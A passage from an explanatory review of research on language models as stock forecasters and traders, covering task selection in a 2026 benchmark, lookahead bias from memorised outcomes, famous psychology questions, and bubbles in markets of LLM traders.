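The model therefore leaned toward gains, but the reason can't be determined from these figures. It may have favored gains regardless of past returns, or it may have extrapolated from stocks that had mostly been rising. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring how each forecast relates to the stock's past returns, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-4o. Their results are not evidence that the 2026 models extrapolate.

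The 78% is also a poor guide to how well GPT-5.6 would do on stocks in general, because Guo and colleagues used the actual outcomes to select the tasks, keeping only those in which the evidence available beforehand supported what then happened. Most of a stock's movement is unpredictable, so a sensible forecast should usually be much smaller than the actual move. Guo and colleagues nevertheless criticize the models for predicting moves that were typically only about 40% as large as the actual ones.

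Guo and colleagues also trained two smaller models on tasks from 2011 to 2023, first with examples of good research and then with rewards based on actual returns. The better model's score for direction and size rose from 27 to 55 out of 100. On all 412 candidate tasks from the latest period, including those they had filtered out, it scored 35, compared with 28 for a simple rule based on momentum. They also report that training made both models less optimistic.

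### When a model already knows the outcome

If a language model's training data run to 2023, they may include how a stock performed in 2020. Using the model to "forecast" that stock's 2020 return may then test its memory rather than its ability to forecast.

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured this problem in Llama-3.3-70B. Meta released the model in December 2024, and its training data end in December 2023. The researchers gave it only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third possible answer. They measured recall as the total probability that the model assigned to "up" and "down".

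For example, Kodak's share price more than quadrupled at one point on July 29, 2020, after news of a government loan. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% without being given any of that news. Average recall was clearly above zero for the years in the training data and dropped almost to zero right afterwards.

This memory improved the model's apparent forecasts. When Gao and colleagues had it judge news headlines, its judgments predicted the next day's returns better where recall was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the relationship between judgments and returns by about a third. In 2024, after the training data ended, recall no longer made a significant difference.

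Memory of actual outcomes should usually make forecasts more accurate, so it is more likely to hide extrapolation than to create it. Chen and colleagues also removed names and dates, and ran additional contests using only returns from after GPT-4o's training data ended. In those contests, the model put about as much weight on the latest week as it had in contests from 2023. Removing names and dates does not fully prevent recall, since a model might still recognize a series of monthly market returns that includes the crash of October 1987. Newly simulated series avoid this problem because they cannot have appeared in the training data.

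Memory may have affected the 2026 models' results more. Their scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points between the first and last of three test periods, while the momentum rule's score stayed about the same. In the last period, all three models scored below that rule. Guo and colleagues controlled what the models could look up, but the models came out after the first test period, so their training data may have included some of its outcomes. The later periods may have been harder for the models, but memory of those outcomes would also produce this decline.

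Famous psychology questions have a similar weakness, because models may have learned the answers from published writing. Bini and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro Tversky and Kahneman's hospital question 100 times each. The models were correct every time, while only about a fifth of the original students were. The models also always said that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing tails after a head. Both questions are common in published writing, and the coin question is also a weak test of the gambler's fallacy because it mentions only one head, not a streak.

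### Model traders and real prices

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, let language models trade with one another. They tested 14 models, all available by April 2026. In most versions, 20 copies of one model, each starting with 100 units of cash and four shares, traded for 20 periods. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal chance. A share was worth 14 units, because that much cash would earn 0.7 in interest, the same as the average dividend. The experimenters bought back all the shares at a fixed price at the end to keep this value constant.

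The model traders extrapolated recent price moves and showed the disposition effect. In some markets the price rose well above 14. The models' trades followed their forecasts much more closely than human investors' trades do. Each model wrote its forecasts and orders in the same response, which makes this close match less surprising.

Extrapolation and the disposition effect are not necessarily errors in such a market. If the other traders buy because the price is rising, it may be right to expect a further rise. A trader who sells a share for 18 when it is worth 14 is also acting sensibly, even if the sale is at a gain.

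Stronger evidence comes from changing the traders' instructions. Prompts designed to suppress particular biases made the bubbles smaller, and prompts designed to encourage them made the bubbles larger, so these biases can affect prices when language models do all the trading. The result also suggests that specific instructions may work better on trading than general warnings did on GPT-4o's market forecasts, although the tasks and models were different.

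None of these studies shows that language models' forecasts affect real stock prices. They plausibly could, because if many investors ask similar models similar questions, their mistakes will be alike and will not cancel out. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the investment website Motley Fool in which two thirds of generative AI users said they had used ChatGPT to help make investment decisions. But the survey does not show how much money they invested on that advice, and people often act only weakly even on their own forecasts. To find an effect on prices, researchers would need records of what the models recommended and of the trades that followed.
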